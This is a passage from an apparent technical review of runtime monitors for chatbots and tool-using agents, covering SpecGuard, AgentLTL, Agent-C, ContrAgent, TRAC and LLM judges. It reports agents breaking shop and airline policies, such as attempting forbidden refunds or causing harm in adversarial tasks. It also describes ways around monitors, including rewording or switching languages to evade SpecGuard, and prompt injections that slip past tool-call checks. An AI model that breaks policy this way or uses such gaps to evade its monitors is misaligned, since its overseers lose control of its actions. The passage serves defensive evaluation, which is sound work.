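SafeMTData labels every complete ActorAttack dialogue as harmful, even if the assistant refuses at the end. SpecGuard's formulas, however, should trigger an alarm only if the assistant gives detailed help without refusing. If the assistant answers only innocent background questions and then refuses the final request, SpecGuard should not raise an alarm, but the benchmark would count that as a miss. If a labelling error causes an alarm in such a dialogue, the benchmark counts it as a success.

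The 90.7% recall may mean that the assistant gave harmful help at an earlier turn in nearly all of these dialogues, or that the labeller mistook harmless answers for harmful ones. Separate results for dialogues that end in refusal would help to decide between these explanations, but Li and colleagues don't report them. The monitor may have been right not to flag some of the roughly 156 dialogues counted as misses.

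An attacker who knows SpecGuard's fixed text patterns could try to evade them by rewording messages or by writing in a language other than Chinese or English, the only two it recognises. Li and colleagues assume an adversary who adapts to the model's replies, but they tested SpecGuard only on recorded dialogues, none of which were written to evade it. They acknowledge that publishing the specifications could help attackers, but argue that it helps defenders more because they can inspect and revise the rules.

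### When one dialogue in a thousand is harmful

More than half the dialogues in each benchmark are harmful. In most real services the share is far smaller, and this changes what an alarm means. If π is the share of harmful dialogues, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

r·π / (r·π + f·(1 − π)).

With one harmful dialogue in 1,000, a million dialogues would give these results:

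| Monitor and benchmark rates | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, SafeDialBench Chinese | 984 | 27,972 | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, SafeDialBench English | 969 | 106,893 | 0.9% |
| SpecGuard, SafeMTData | 907 | 35,964 | 2.5% |
| WildGuard, SafeDialBench English | 488 | 8,991 | 5.1% |

On the English benchmark, SpecGuard's precision falls from about 92% to 0.9%, and its F1 from 0.942 to 0.018. The ranking also changes because, although WildGuard misses half the harmful dialogues, its alarms would be more than five times as likely as SpecGuard's to be correct. On the Chinese benchmark, SpecGuard's alarms would still be more reliable than WildGuard's.

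At this base rate, a monitor with SpecGuard's recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be correct. Such a monitor would raise one or two false alarms on the English benchmark's 1,634 harmless dialogues, too few to establish the rate. About 3,000 harmless dialogues with no alarms would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

These figures may be too pessimistic for an ordinary service. The harmless dialogues in a safety benchmark often involve sensitive subjects, but a customer asking about delivery dates says little that the matchers would detect. Li and colleagues give no false-positive rate for everyday traffic. A company could easily measure it by running the monitor on its own logs, since nearly every alarm there would be false.

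A monitor that is too inaccurate to justify withholding replies can still select dialogues for a slower, more accurate check. With a false-positive rate of 10.7%, withholding replies whenever the monitor flags a dialogue would block a reply in about one in nine harmless dialogues. If the flagged dialogues went to the slower check instead, that check would have to read only about 11% of all dialogues.

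### Memory in the formula

Another way to handle a harmful aim from many turns earlier is to use formulas about the past, as TemporalGuard does. Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled presented TemporalGuard in July 2026 in *Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations*. *SoK* and *CaMeLoT* describe TemporalGuard's method but not how often it detects violations.

SpecGuard's formula 5 shows what past-time logic can do. A monitor can detect the same pattern by checking at every turn whether this formula is true:

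continuation ∧ D ∧ ⊖ harmful_objective

To cover any distance, the designer replaces "previous" with "once":

continuation ∧ D ∧ O harmful_objective

This version catches the dialogue with the idle turn about the weather, and it needs only one bit of memory. If an old objective should expire when the user clearly abandons it, the last part of the formula can become (¬abandoned) S harmful_objective. A reviewer can then see in the formula how long an objective counts, whereas in SpecGuard this depends on when the labeller considers an objective "active".

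The longer memory makes a labelling error more serious. In formula 5, a false *harmful_objective* label affects only the next turn. With "once", it stays in force for the rest of the dialogue, so a later request to continue may set off a false alarm. SpecGuard's one-turn limit contains such errors but misses slower attacks.

The programme of Runtime Verification 2026 lists two more papers by the same four researchers, *DejaVuGuard* and *Monitoring LLM Conversations with First-Order Temporal Logic*. With first-order variables, a rule could require that a user returns to the same objective rather than to any objective.

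### Checking what a reply rests on

A conversation can also go wrong when a reply relies on something the participants have already withdrawn. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for this problem that does not use temporal-logic formulas. A language model assigns each utterance one or more of eight operations: observe, hypothesise, support, undermine, revise, expand awareness, resolve and question. An ordinary program then updates a map that records each claim, its status, and the earlier claims it depends on.

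Suppose a customer says that a laptop is still sealed, and the assistant concludes that the return is free. The map links this conclusion to the claim about the seal. Later the customer admits to having opened the box, and the program marks that claim as abandoned. If the assistant now offers a free return label, the check follows the links back from that offer. It accepts a reply only if none of the claims it reaches has been abandoned, so it rejects this one. The check takes time proportional to the size of the map and needs no language model.

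For this one case, a past-time formula would also work:

G(offer → ((¬opened) S sealed))

But the designer would have to foresee the laptop, the seal and the link between them. The map records claims and their dependencies as they come up, so it is better for open-ended discussion. A temporal formula is better for a rule that a company can write down in advance.

He and colleagues mainly tested whether the map helps models answer questions. One benchmark presents a long series of facts, replaces 35–40% of them along the way and asks for the current values. On questions that need only one fact, accuracy ranged from 0.46 to 0.95 across models without the map and from 0.94 to 0.98 with it. In these tests the program received structured updates from the benchmark, so no language model had to interpret the text. When GPT-4o extracted the updates from raw text, the system still did better than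 one that retrieves passages from the conversation. The experiments do not measure how often the check catches a manipulated reply.

The verifier would not replace SpecGuard. It assumes that an attacker can influence the reply but cannot alter the conversation record. In a multi-turn jailbreak, however, the attacker writes half of that record. The verifier would therefore accept a harmful answer that rests entirely on claims the user has made and never withdrawn.

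### SpecGuard's claim to be first

Li and colleagues' broader claim, that theirs is the first runtime verification of a language model's conversational behaviour, is wrong because TemporalGuard and the TRAC monitor of Alamdari and colleagues both came earlier. *RvLLM* (2025), which came earlier still, checks models' outputs against rules written by domain experts. It turns these rules into propositional formulas and derives their consequences step by step, so it is runtime verification without temporal operators.

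The narrow claim, that no formal set of specifications for multi-turn jailbreaks existed before, is more plausible. TRAC checks whatever formulas a designer supplies and comes with none for jailbreaks, and RvLLM relies on experts to write the rules for each field. SpecGuard's ten formulas can be reused with a different labeller that supplies the same fifteen propositions. Replacing the 52 matchers with a trained model would show how much of SpecGuard's performance depends on its text patterns.

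## Monitoring an agent's tool calls and acting on the verdict

A simple parser can label most of an agent's tool calls because their names, arguments and results arrive as structured data, whereas SpecGuard needs 52 text patterns to label a dialogue. A monitor between the agent and its tools can also stop a call before it takes effect.

### What a tool call leaves open

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, tested how much labelling errors affect the monitoring of tool calls. They ran their monitor, ContrAgent, on 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken the rules of SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures (distinct from SOP-Bench). It caught 75.1% of these runs. When they corrected its most influential label, whether the requested action had succeeded, in every run, the figure rose only to 75.4%. They attribute the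 remaining misses to violations that their rules didn't cover.

A tool call shows what the agent asked a tool to do, but not whether the arguments are true or whether the customer agreed. If the assistant requests a refund with the reason "arrived broken", a parser can read the reason but can't check whether the item arrived broken. In the tests of Agent-C, the system that Kamath and colleagues presented in December 2025, some actions require the customer's explicit approval, which the agent itself records by calling a tool the researchers added, *action_confirmed*. If the customer writes "Hmm, I suppose" and the agent calls the tool, the trace shows consent even though the reply was ambiguous.

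A monitor can at least check where a value came from. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) require every identifier, file path and number in an agent's final answer to appear in some tool's output. They asked three models where functions and classes are defined in 16 Python repositories. With an ordinary prompt, the two larger models answered correctly about half the time, but none of their correct answers passed this check, apparently because the models had answered from memory. The larger models improved under a stricter prompt mostly through refusals, which always pass because they contain nothing to check.

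A value from a tool's output can still be dangerous. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or a search result that the agent will read. ContrAgent treats a value as untrusted if it arrived through a tool and the user never mentioned it, and blocks actions aimed at such a value unless the task allows for it. On recorded attacks against 22 models, this reduced the success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some of these made the agent give the attacker's answer in its reply, which a monitor of tool calls cannot detect. The others used legitimate values as arguments.

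### AgentLTL

AgentLTL, published in July 2026, records each call as a name, arguments, a result and a position in the trace. Its rules combine the LTLf operators with built-in predicates such as these:

| Predicate | True when |
|---|---|
| Called(t) | the agent called tool t at least once |
| CalledWith(t, a) | some call to t had the arguments a |
| CalledN(t, n, =) | the agent called t exactly n times |
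| Before(t₁, t₂) | the agent called both tools, and its first call to t₁ came before its first call to t₂ |
| BranchCalled(t⁺, t⁻) | the agent called t⁺ and never called t⁻ |

The first-order part consists of quantifiers over values in the trace. For example, this rule requires the agent to pass every number in a list to tool_b:

∀x ∈ D. CalledWith(tool_b, {i: x})

A program extracts the set D from the trace, makes one copy of the formula for each value, and checks every copy.

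Before(pay, ship) is false if a visitor leaves without buying, so Rule A must be written as Called(ship) → Before(pay, ship). Before also ignores the arguments of tool calls, so a designer who wants to catch a refund to Ben after Ana authenticates must write a custom predicate.

Another pitfall is that the paper's appendix defines built-in predicates over the whole trace, regardless of the temporal operators around them, so G(Called(search) → F Called(cite)) is true even if the agent cites a source first and searches afterwards. To require the intended order, the formula needs a user-defined predicate that depends on the current position.

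After a run, AgentLTL computes a compliance score from the weights w_i of the rules:

C = 1 − (sum of the weights of violated rules) / (sum of all weights)

The benchmark has six kinds of rules. Rules about the overall sequence of calls have weight 4, rules about the order of two calls have weight 3, as do rules about the number of calls, and rules about the choice between two branches have weight 2. Rules about arguments have weight 1.5 if the prompt supplies the values and 1 if they include computed values. With one rule of each kind, an agent that breaks only the sequence rule scores 1 − 4/14.5, or 0.72. The score is useful for comparing agents, but an agent can still score well if it ships one parcel that hasn't been paid for.

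AgentLTL can also apply the same rules before a call runs. It adds the proposed call to the trace and blocks it if that would make any rule impossible to satisfy. It waits until the run ends to check rules that no call can make impossible to satisfy, including all pure liveness rules. Elkoussy and Perez tested two forms of enforcement. "Block and warn" stops the call and explains why, but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call. "Soft block" doesn't let repeated calls through and ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

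The experiment ran seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, which required 2 to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. The table shows the mean compliance score over 360 runs per model and setting.

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
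| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block and warn helped five models and slightly hurt the two that had complied best on their own. It also raised the share of correct answers by 1.9 percentage points on average. Soft block gave three models their lowest score, because ending a run early leaves the rest of the procedure undone.

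Without enforcement, the models mostly chose the right tools but called them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94% of runs but satisfied only 15% of the sequence rules, so checking answers alone would have missed the problem. A wrong order may do no harm in the benchmark, where the tools only do arithmetic, but it would matter if a tool shipped parcels.

AgentLTL's software apparently applies a stricter test to sequence rules than the published one. A sequence rule requires the prescribed calls to occur in order somewhere in the trace, so an agent can always satisfy it later by starting again. By the paper's definition, AgentLTL should therefore wait until the end of the run to judge this rule, yet a large share of the interventions in the enforcement results concerned sequence rules.

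The compliance score can also serve as a reward in training. After such training, Qwen3-4B's mean compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. Compliance made up only half of the reward, and the rest depended on the answer and on similarity to a reference run, so the rules may not account for the whole gain.

### Agent-C

Agent-C's rules refer directly to the arguments of calls. Rule A becomes

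Before(ship(order = o₁), True, pay(order = o₂), o₁ == o₂)

The software translates this into first-order logic, where t and t′ are positions in the trace:

∀t (tool_t = ship → ∃t′ < t (tool_t′ = pay ∧ order_t′ = order_t))

A payment for one order therefore doesn't permit the shipment of another. "True" makes the rule apply to every shipment, and a designer can replace it with a narrower condition. The language also has After (a later call must follow), Seq (two calls must occur in order), Forall and Exists, but no "next" operator.

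Rules can refer to the outputs of earlier calls and to the current state of the shop's database. In one retail test, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account, which the policy forbids. The trace may not contain the original payment method, so the rule calls *payment_method_same*, a read-only function that looks it up. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions contained the policy.

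For models whose token probabilities are available, Agent-C checks a call in these steps:

1. The model generates the tool's name and then its arguments. If an argument has the wrong type, the software deletes it and the model tries again.
2. Once the call is complete, Agent-C looks up the database facts that the rules need.
3. Z3, a solver for logical formulas, determines whether any continuation of the trace, including the new call, could satisfy all the rules.
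4. If the solver finds that one could, the tool runs. Otherwise Agent-C deletes the call and the model generates another.
5. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context instead.

The check in step 3, which basic TRAC does not perform, allows Agent-C to reject a call that brings two rules into conflict before the agent has broken either. The solver had a two-minute limit. Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver returns a positive answer, so it rejects the call if the solver runs out of time.

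Commercial providers don't expose all the token probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to prompt for a whole new call, which works but is less efficient. In retail tests with Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42.1% of tasks when Agent-C could delete part of the output, and 36.5% when it had to prompt again. Prompting again also raised the number of discarded tokens per run from 18 to 257.

### The retail and airline tests

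Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays a customer with a request. They added 17 adversarial tasks in each domain, in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as another person's order details. With Agent-C, every agent followed the encoded rules in all tasks and did no harm in the adversarial ones. The table shows the agents' results without Agent-C and its effect on task success.

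| Agent and domain | Followed the rules without Agent-C | Completed tasks without | Completed tasks with | Adversarial tasks with harm, without Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% | 2.0% |
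| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% | 5.9% |

A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so part of the increase may come from runs in which the agent already did what the customer wanted but broke a rule. In the conference version, Kamath and colleagues report that the completion rate for both domains combined rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. For Qwen3-32B, the average time per task rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

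The 100% figure measures conformance to the rules as the researchers encoded them. Agent-C blocks any call that would break one of these rules, so full conformance follows from its design. The tests confirm that the software works and that the agents can still do their jobs, but not that the rules express everything in the written policy or that an agent which called *action_confirmed* really had the customer's approval. Agent-C also doesn't check what the agent tells the customer. No harm occurred in 34 adversarial tasks, but at 95% confidence the true rate on similar tasks could still be up to about 8%.

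A score of 100% is limited evidence that an agent's rules are adequate, as an experiment with generated rules shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and an agent using the result again scored 100% and completed the same share of tasks as under the hand-written rules. The generated rule for accessing a user's details, as printed in the paper, requires the agent to have identified some user, but only the hand-written version checks that this is the user whose details the agent requests. Kamath and colleagues call both versions correct, but under the printed generated rule alone, Ana could identify herself and then ask for Ben's details.

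### Other monitors for tool calls

ContrAgent, the contract-based supervisor from September 2026, splits each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, if a policy service supplies valid refund limits, the agent must stay within them. When something goes wrong, the monitor can report whether the service or the agent was at fault. Like TRAC, ContrAgent progresses a residual formula after each action.

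Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on seven SOPBench domains with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Without protection, the agent completed 91% of permitted tasks but correctly held back on only 32% of forbidden ones. With the procedure in its prompt, the figures were 64% and 94%, and with ContrAgent they were 90% and 98%. When a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was the agent, the rate of correctly holding back fell from 94% to 45% with the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The share of permitted tasks completed with ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, since a monitor can't make a weak agent more capable.

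The temporal expressions in Sheffler's *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* are better suited to testing, for example checking whether a change of model has broken a working system. ShieldAgent (2025) extracts its rules from policy documents and, according to Xiao and colleagues, compiles them into probabilistic rule circuits. Its assessments are therefore probabilistic, whereas ContrAgent's verdicts follow logically from the recorded actions.

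### Agents that work in parallel

All these monitors need a trace whose steps have a single order, which may not exist when several agents work at once. For example, a billing agent might charge a card while a warehouse agent on another computer orders the shipment. The computers' clocks may differ by a second, and their messages may reach the monitor in either order. The monitor could record {pay}, {ship} or {ship}, {pay}, and these traces would get opposite verdicts under Rule A.

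Agent-C's guarantee has a related weakness, because it assumes that no other process changes the tools' state. If another agent cancels the order between the database lookup and the shipment, the solver will have approved the call on outdated facts.

Distributed-systems researchers replace clock time with a relation called "happened before", which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978. One event happened before another if the same agent performed them in that order, if the first was the sending of a message and the second was its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from the first to the second. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other.

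Causal past logic applies the past-time operators to this relation. At each event, "once" covers only that event and those that happened before it. Rule A is still written ship → O pay, but it now requires a chain of messages or local steps from the payment to the shipment.

| What happens | Payment in the shipment's causal past? | Rule A |
|---|---|---|
| Billing charges the card and informs the warehouse, which then ships. | yes | satisfied |
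| Billing charges the card, and the warehouse ships before the message arrives. | no | violated |
| The warehouse ships, and billing charges the card afterwards. | no | violated |

In the second row, the payment may have come first in clock time, but the warehouse agent had no information showing that it had. The agent acted correctly by luck, and the card might be declined next time. The verdict doesn't depend on the order in which the monitor receives the records.

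The agents can compute the "once" operator themselves. Each keeps one bit for O pay, sets it after a payment, and attaches it to every message. An agent that receives a message with the bit set also sets its own. The method requires a record of every channel that carries information. If the warehouse agent learned about the payment from a shared database and nobody recorded that lookup, the monitor would report a false violation.

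A monitor that checks only the causal past also misses some conflicts. Suppose a rule forbids a refund if the same order was refunded earlier. If two agents refund an order concurrently, neither refund is in the other's causal past, so both comply and the customer gets the money twice. To prevent this, the agents need a lock or a single service that handles all refunds.

### Responding to a violation

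When a monitor detects or predicts a violation, the simplest response is to block the step, as SpecGuard does by holding replies in a buffer. The agent also needs instructions on what to do instead. When an agent tries to issue a refund too early, ContrAgent can reject the call and tell the agent to check the policy first. It can also redirect the call to a safer tool or pass the decision to a person.

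Feedback works only if the agent uses it. In SOPBench's healthcare tasks, ContrAgent reduced success from 90% to 83% because the agent didn't try again after receiving the feedback, although it could have.

Alamdari and colleagues tested three other responses in an extended version of TRAC that acts before a predicted violation:

- **Resampling.** The model generates five outputs, and the monitor selects the one with the fewest predicted violations.
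- **Reminding.** The monitor adds the residual formula, in ordinary language, to the prompt and tells the model to check that it complies. In the shop, the reminder might be "A handover is still due."
- **Switching.** Another model chooses the next action. In the experiment this was the same model with a prompt that contained only the rules and not the task.

Resampling works when the model breaks a rule only occasionally. If each output has an independent 20% chance of breaking the rule, all five samples will break it only 0.03% of the time. If the model has misunderstood the rule, all five will probably contain the same mistake, and a reminder is more likely to help. Switching to another model gives the rules priority, but if that model doesn't know the task, it may choose a harmless action that achieves nothing.

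### Predicting violations

To predict a violation, TRAC samples several possible continuations of the run, labels them, and progresses the formula through each one. With m continuations of k steps, the estimated risk is

(number of continuations with a violation) / m

The monitor intervenes if this estimate exceeds a threshold. In the experiments, k was 3. Because the monitor makes a separate estimate for each rule, it can remind the agent of the rule at risk.

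Sampling ten continuations of three steps each requires 30 extra outputs at every step of the real run, and it can still miss rare events. If the true risk is 5%, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten contains a violation (0.95^10). The published method also gives the agent empty inputs after the first imagined step, so the agent doesn't receive what its tools would have returned. This makes violations caused by unexpected tool results hard to predict.

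Alamdari and colleagues ran each method 40 times in each of the three environments from their labelling tests. In ScienceWorld, the task was mixing paints. The agents received the rules at every step but sometimes broke them. For every combination of model and environment, at least one response reduced the violation rate, though by varying amounts. Task rewards did not fall significantly.

This is encouraging, but "at least one" is a low standard. If the three responses had no effect, the best of them would beat the baseline by chance in about three out of four comparisons. A company also has to choose its response before it knows which one will work. The researchers chose models that were capable but still broke rules fairly often, so stronger models may have less to gain.

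A learned model of the agent makes prediction much cheaper. ProbGuard (2025) represents the agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other one. Xiao and colleagues describe it as estimating future risk from this learned model and intervening when the risk reaches a threshold. If P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from state s to s′, the risk of reaching an unsafe state within k steps is

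R_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · R_{k−1}(s′)

for every safe state s, while R_k is 1 for an unsafe state at any k and R_0 is 0 for a safe one.

For example, a shop might look at 1,000 past steps at which an order was waiting for payment. Suppose the customer paid at the next step in 250 cases, the assistant shipped without payment in 50, and nothing changed in the other 700. The risk of an unpaid shipment is then

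- within one step: 5%
- within two steps: 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 8.5%
- within three steps: 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.085 = 11%
- eventually: 0.05 / 0.3 = 16.7%

With a threshold of 10%, the monitor would intervene at the first step if it looked three steps ahead, but never if it looked only two ahead. With three steps, it would intervene in every order that waits for payment, although the customer would have paid first in 83% of them. This does little harm if the intervention is a reminder, but the shop loses most of its sales if the intervention ends the conversation.

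More detailed states can reduce this waste. The shop could use a separate state for orders in which the customer is pressing for fast delivery, and might find that most unpaid shipments come from those. But estimating probabilities for more states requires more past runs, and the estimates may no longer apply after the company changes the model or its prompt. Sampling from the current model avoids the second problem.

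### What blocking cannot do

Blocking can enforce a safety property if the monitor checks every relevant action before it happens. In Rule A, the dangerous action is the shipment, so if the monitor blocks any shipment attempted before payment, no trace can violate the rule, whatever the agent does.

Rule B requires the assistant to do something, and the monitor can't make that happen by rejecting actions. A deadline doesn't solve this. At the last permitted step, the monitor can reject every action except the handover, but the agent may keep proposing other actions until its budget runs out.

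Agent monitors differ in how they handle rules that require a tool call. AgentLTL checks these rules only after the run. If an Agent-C agent tries to finish with a required call outstanding, the session ends in an error state, and the theorem that every run complies covers only runs that end normally. ContrAgent lists the outstanding duties at the end of the session, asks the agent to perform them, and records a violation if it still doesn't. When a rule requires a particular tool immediately after some event, ContrAgent rejects everything else until the agent calls that tool.

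A monitor that is allowed to act can carry out some required steps itself. For example, ordinary code can call the transfer tool when a handover is due. This works for actions that need no judgement, provided that the tool is available and a colleague answers. It doesn't work for events outside the company's control, such as a customer's payment. If goods are shipped on credit and a rule requires every shipment to be followed eventually by payment, the monitor can at most send the customer a reminder.

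Blocking also comes too late for rules about results, because the monitor can check a result only after the tool has run. Xiao and colleagues point out that withholding a forbidden result from the agent doesn't undo what the tool did. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping halfway can also cause damage. If an agent has charged a card and the monitor then blocks the shipment and ends the run, the customer has paid but receives nothing. The designer therefore has to decide for each action whether to block it, reverse earlier steps or call a person. The shop could define a refund as the way to undo the charge and have ordinary code issue it whenever the shipment fails.

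## Monitors compared with language models as judges

Instead of building a monitor, a company could give a capable language model the whole log and the rule in ordinary English, and ask whether the log complies. This LLM judge needs no formula or list of propositions. Writing formulas is slow and even specialists make mistakes, so a monitor is worth the effort only if it finds violations more reliably or at lower cost than the judge. SpecGuard's results don't show whether monitors do, because the guard models it outperformed read each turn separately, not the whole log.

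### The TRAC auditing experiment

Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches in the three text environments where they had measured labelling accuracy. The agents had rules in their prompts and sometimes broke them.

| Environment | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | 27 | Deliver package 2 before package 1. |
| TextWorld | 4 | After taking an item, examine it at the next step. |
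| ScienceWorld | 5 | Measure the temperature of substance B before putting it into a box. |

The auditors then had to find the violations in the finished logs. There were four methods:

1. A zero-shot judge received the log and the rules in English.
2. A few-shot judge also received one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule.
3. A few-shot judge with true labels also received the propositions true at each step, which ordinary code had read from the simulation.
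4. In the monitor, a language model only labelled the steps, and TRAC with Reset, which restarts a rule after each verdict, did the rest.

Over 40 runs, the monitor had the highest F1 scores in all three environments. With a small model as its labeller, it matched or beat the largest models acting as judges, even in IPC-Trucks, where every labeller got more than a fifth of the labels wrong. The judges missed violations and flagged compliant actions.

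In IPC-Trucks, a complete run with 20 packages takes about 60 loading, unloading and delivery actions, so a judge has to consider some 1,600 combinations of action and rule in a single reply. The published prompt specifies one line per action and includes no instruction to reason first. The monitor splits the same task into small questions and uses a program for the bookkeeping. Some of its advantage may therefore come from dividing the work, and a judge that received one rule at a time might have done better.

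Giving a judge the true labels helps to separate two kinds of mistake. The judge may miss an event, such as a delivery, or it may recognise every event and still misapply the rule. True labels should prevent the first kind, but they did not reliably improve the judges' F1. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that the judges had trouble with patterns over time, not only with recognising facts.

The conclusion is less secure because the prompt for this condition lets the judge use the current action, past actions and the labels for the current step, but not the labels for earlier steps. A monitor's residual formula keeps whatever matters from earlier labels, whereas the judge had to work it out again from the text of past actions. The added labels also made the log longer and more crowded, which may have offset some of their benefit.

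### Tests on synthetic traces

A second set of experiments made labelling trivial. Each step was a sentence such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and the attributes were random, so a model couldn't predict the next step. The model only had to decide whether the whole trace satisfied a rule. Half of the traces did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), which requires event A and then event B at some later step. The complex rule was a tree with 16 alternative paths, each a series of events that had to occur in order. Alamdari and colleagues made the task harder in three ways.

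| What increased | Small models, simple rule | Frontier models, simple rule | Frontier models, complex rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | worse from a gap of about 10, then close to guessing | accuracy stayed high | accuracy fell |
| Rules to judge at once, from 1 to 20 | accuracy fell | no marked fall | accuracy fell |
| Propositions per step | accuracy fell | accuracy stayed high | accuracy fell |

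The gap does not affect a monitor, because the residual formula contains F B as long as B is outstanding. The researchers did not run TRAC on these traces because it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct.

The tests don't fully separate the possible causes of failure. A larger gap between events needed a longer trace, so either the distance or the amount of text could have caused errors. The typical gap also rose from about 23 steps to 117 as the number of complex rules rose from one to five. It was only about 40 steps with 20 rules, so longer gaps cannot explain any further loss of accuracy between five rules and 20.

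The complex rule is also unlike most company policies, which use the short patterns that Dwyer and colleagues catalogued. The frontier models' good results on the simple formula better indicate how well they would judge a single rule such as "no shipping before payment", but a manual with dozens of rules is closer to the harder conditions.

The researchers also tested whether clearer wording helps. They described each of seven patterns in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula added. None of the three reliably improved accuracy across models and patterns.

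One informal description in this test, that after a square a fox should not appear until a circle does, was ambiguous. Many readers would accept a trace with a square but no circle, but that trace violated the formula, which used the strong until. The precise version required a circle to appear. Since precise wording brought no reliable improvement, this kind of ambiguity probably wasn't the main cause of the errors.

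### Who decides which verdict is correct

In the auditing experiment, the correct verdicts came from running TRAC with Reset on perfect labels. The monitor under test used the same formulas and restarts, so it could lose points only through wrong labels. A language model judge also lost points if it interpreted the English rule differently, even if its interpretation was reasonable.

If a rule says that a truck may load package 1 at most once, and an agent loads it at steps 1, 5 and 9, most people would count violations at steps 5 and 9. If the proposition is true only at the moment of loading, the monitor reports a violation at step 5 and restarts. It then treats the loading at step 9 as the first, so a judge's flag at step 9 counts as a false positive.

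The judges also used a different scale from the monitor: they had to label each action as compliant or a violation, while the monitor has three verdicts. The published F1 counts correctly detected satisfactions as well as violations, but an action can comply with a rule long before the monitor reports the rule as satisfied.

The design also hides errors in the formulas, because a formula that misstates the English rule makes the monitor and the reference verdict wrong in the same way. This risk is serious. A survey by Dantas and colleagues reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. A judge doesn't need a translation, but it has to interpret the rule again for every log.

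Comparisons of monitors and LLM judges against an independent reference have had mixed results. For *OpenComputer* (2026), human annotators assessed 120 tasks that agents had carried out on a computer. Hand-written checking programs agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, while an LLM judge agreed on 95. But the programs could inspect the application's final state directly and the judge had only screenshots, so the difference reflects access to information more than logic. *NEXUS* (2026) presents a fast structured monitor for tool calls, which scored an F1 of 0.881 on a 200-case benchmark, compared with 0.956 for GPT-4o as a judge. Neither study tested rules in temporal logic.

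### A judge that checks each step

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, avoided the problem of the reference by building runs with known faults. A scripted agent handled refund requests correctly in six steps. A program then changed one step at a time to create 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six fault types, which Mohammadi mixed with 100 correct runs. One fault type was a skipped eligibility check before a refund. This breaks the rule G(refund → O eligibility_checked), which has the same form as Rule A.

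| Method | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Checker with eight coded rules | 66.7% | 0% |
| 14B judge that reads only the request and reply | 61.3% | 33% |
| 14B judge told to check each step | 85.7% | 0% |
| Majority of three such judgements | 84.3% | 1% |
| 8B judge told to check each step | 99.0% | 100% |

The 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, caught all 50 skipped eligibility checks when prompted to examine each step. That is a strong result for a 2024 model smaller than most models that failed as judges in the TRAC experiment. However, the runs were short and contained at most one fault each. The judge never had to connect events ten steps apart, which is about the distance at which small models began to fail on the synthetic traces.

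The model's instructions mattered as well as its access to the log. When the same model read every step but was told to judge only the final reply, it was worse at telling faulty runs from correct ones. On the four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, the gap between the percentage of faulty runs it flagged and the percentage of matching correct runs it flagged fell from 100 points to 69.

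The 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, flagged nearly every faulty run but also every correct one, so its verdicts did not help distinguish the two. A test using only faulty runs would have made it look almost perfect. The 14B judge raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs contained faults, only 55% of its alarms would be correct.

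The coded rules missed every run in which the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, because no rule covered this fault. Mohammadi later tried a rule that required the agent to call the tools in a fixed order. It caught all 50 of these faults and raised no alarm on the scripted correct runs, but it flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that the other eight rules had passed. A temporal formula written from a tidy example could be too strict in the same way.

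### Newer models and judges with tools

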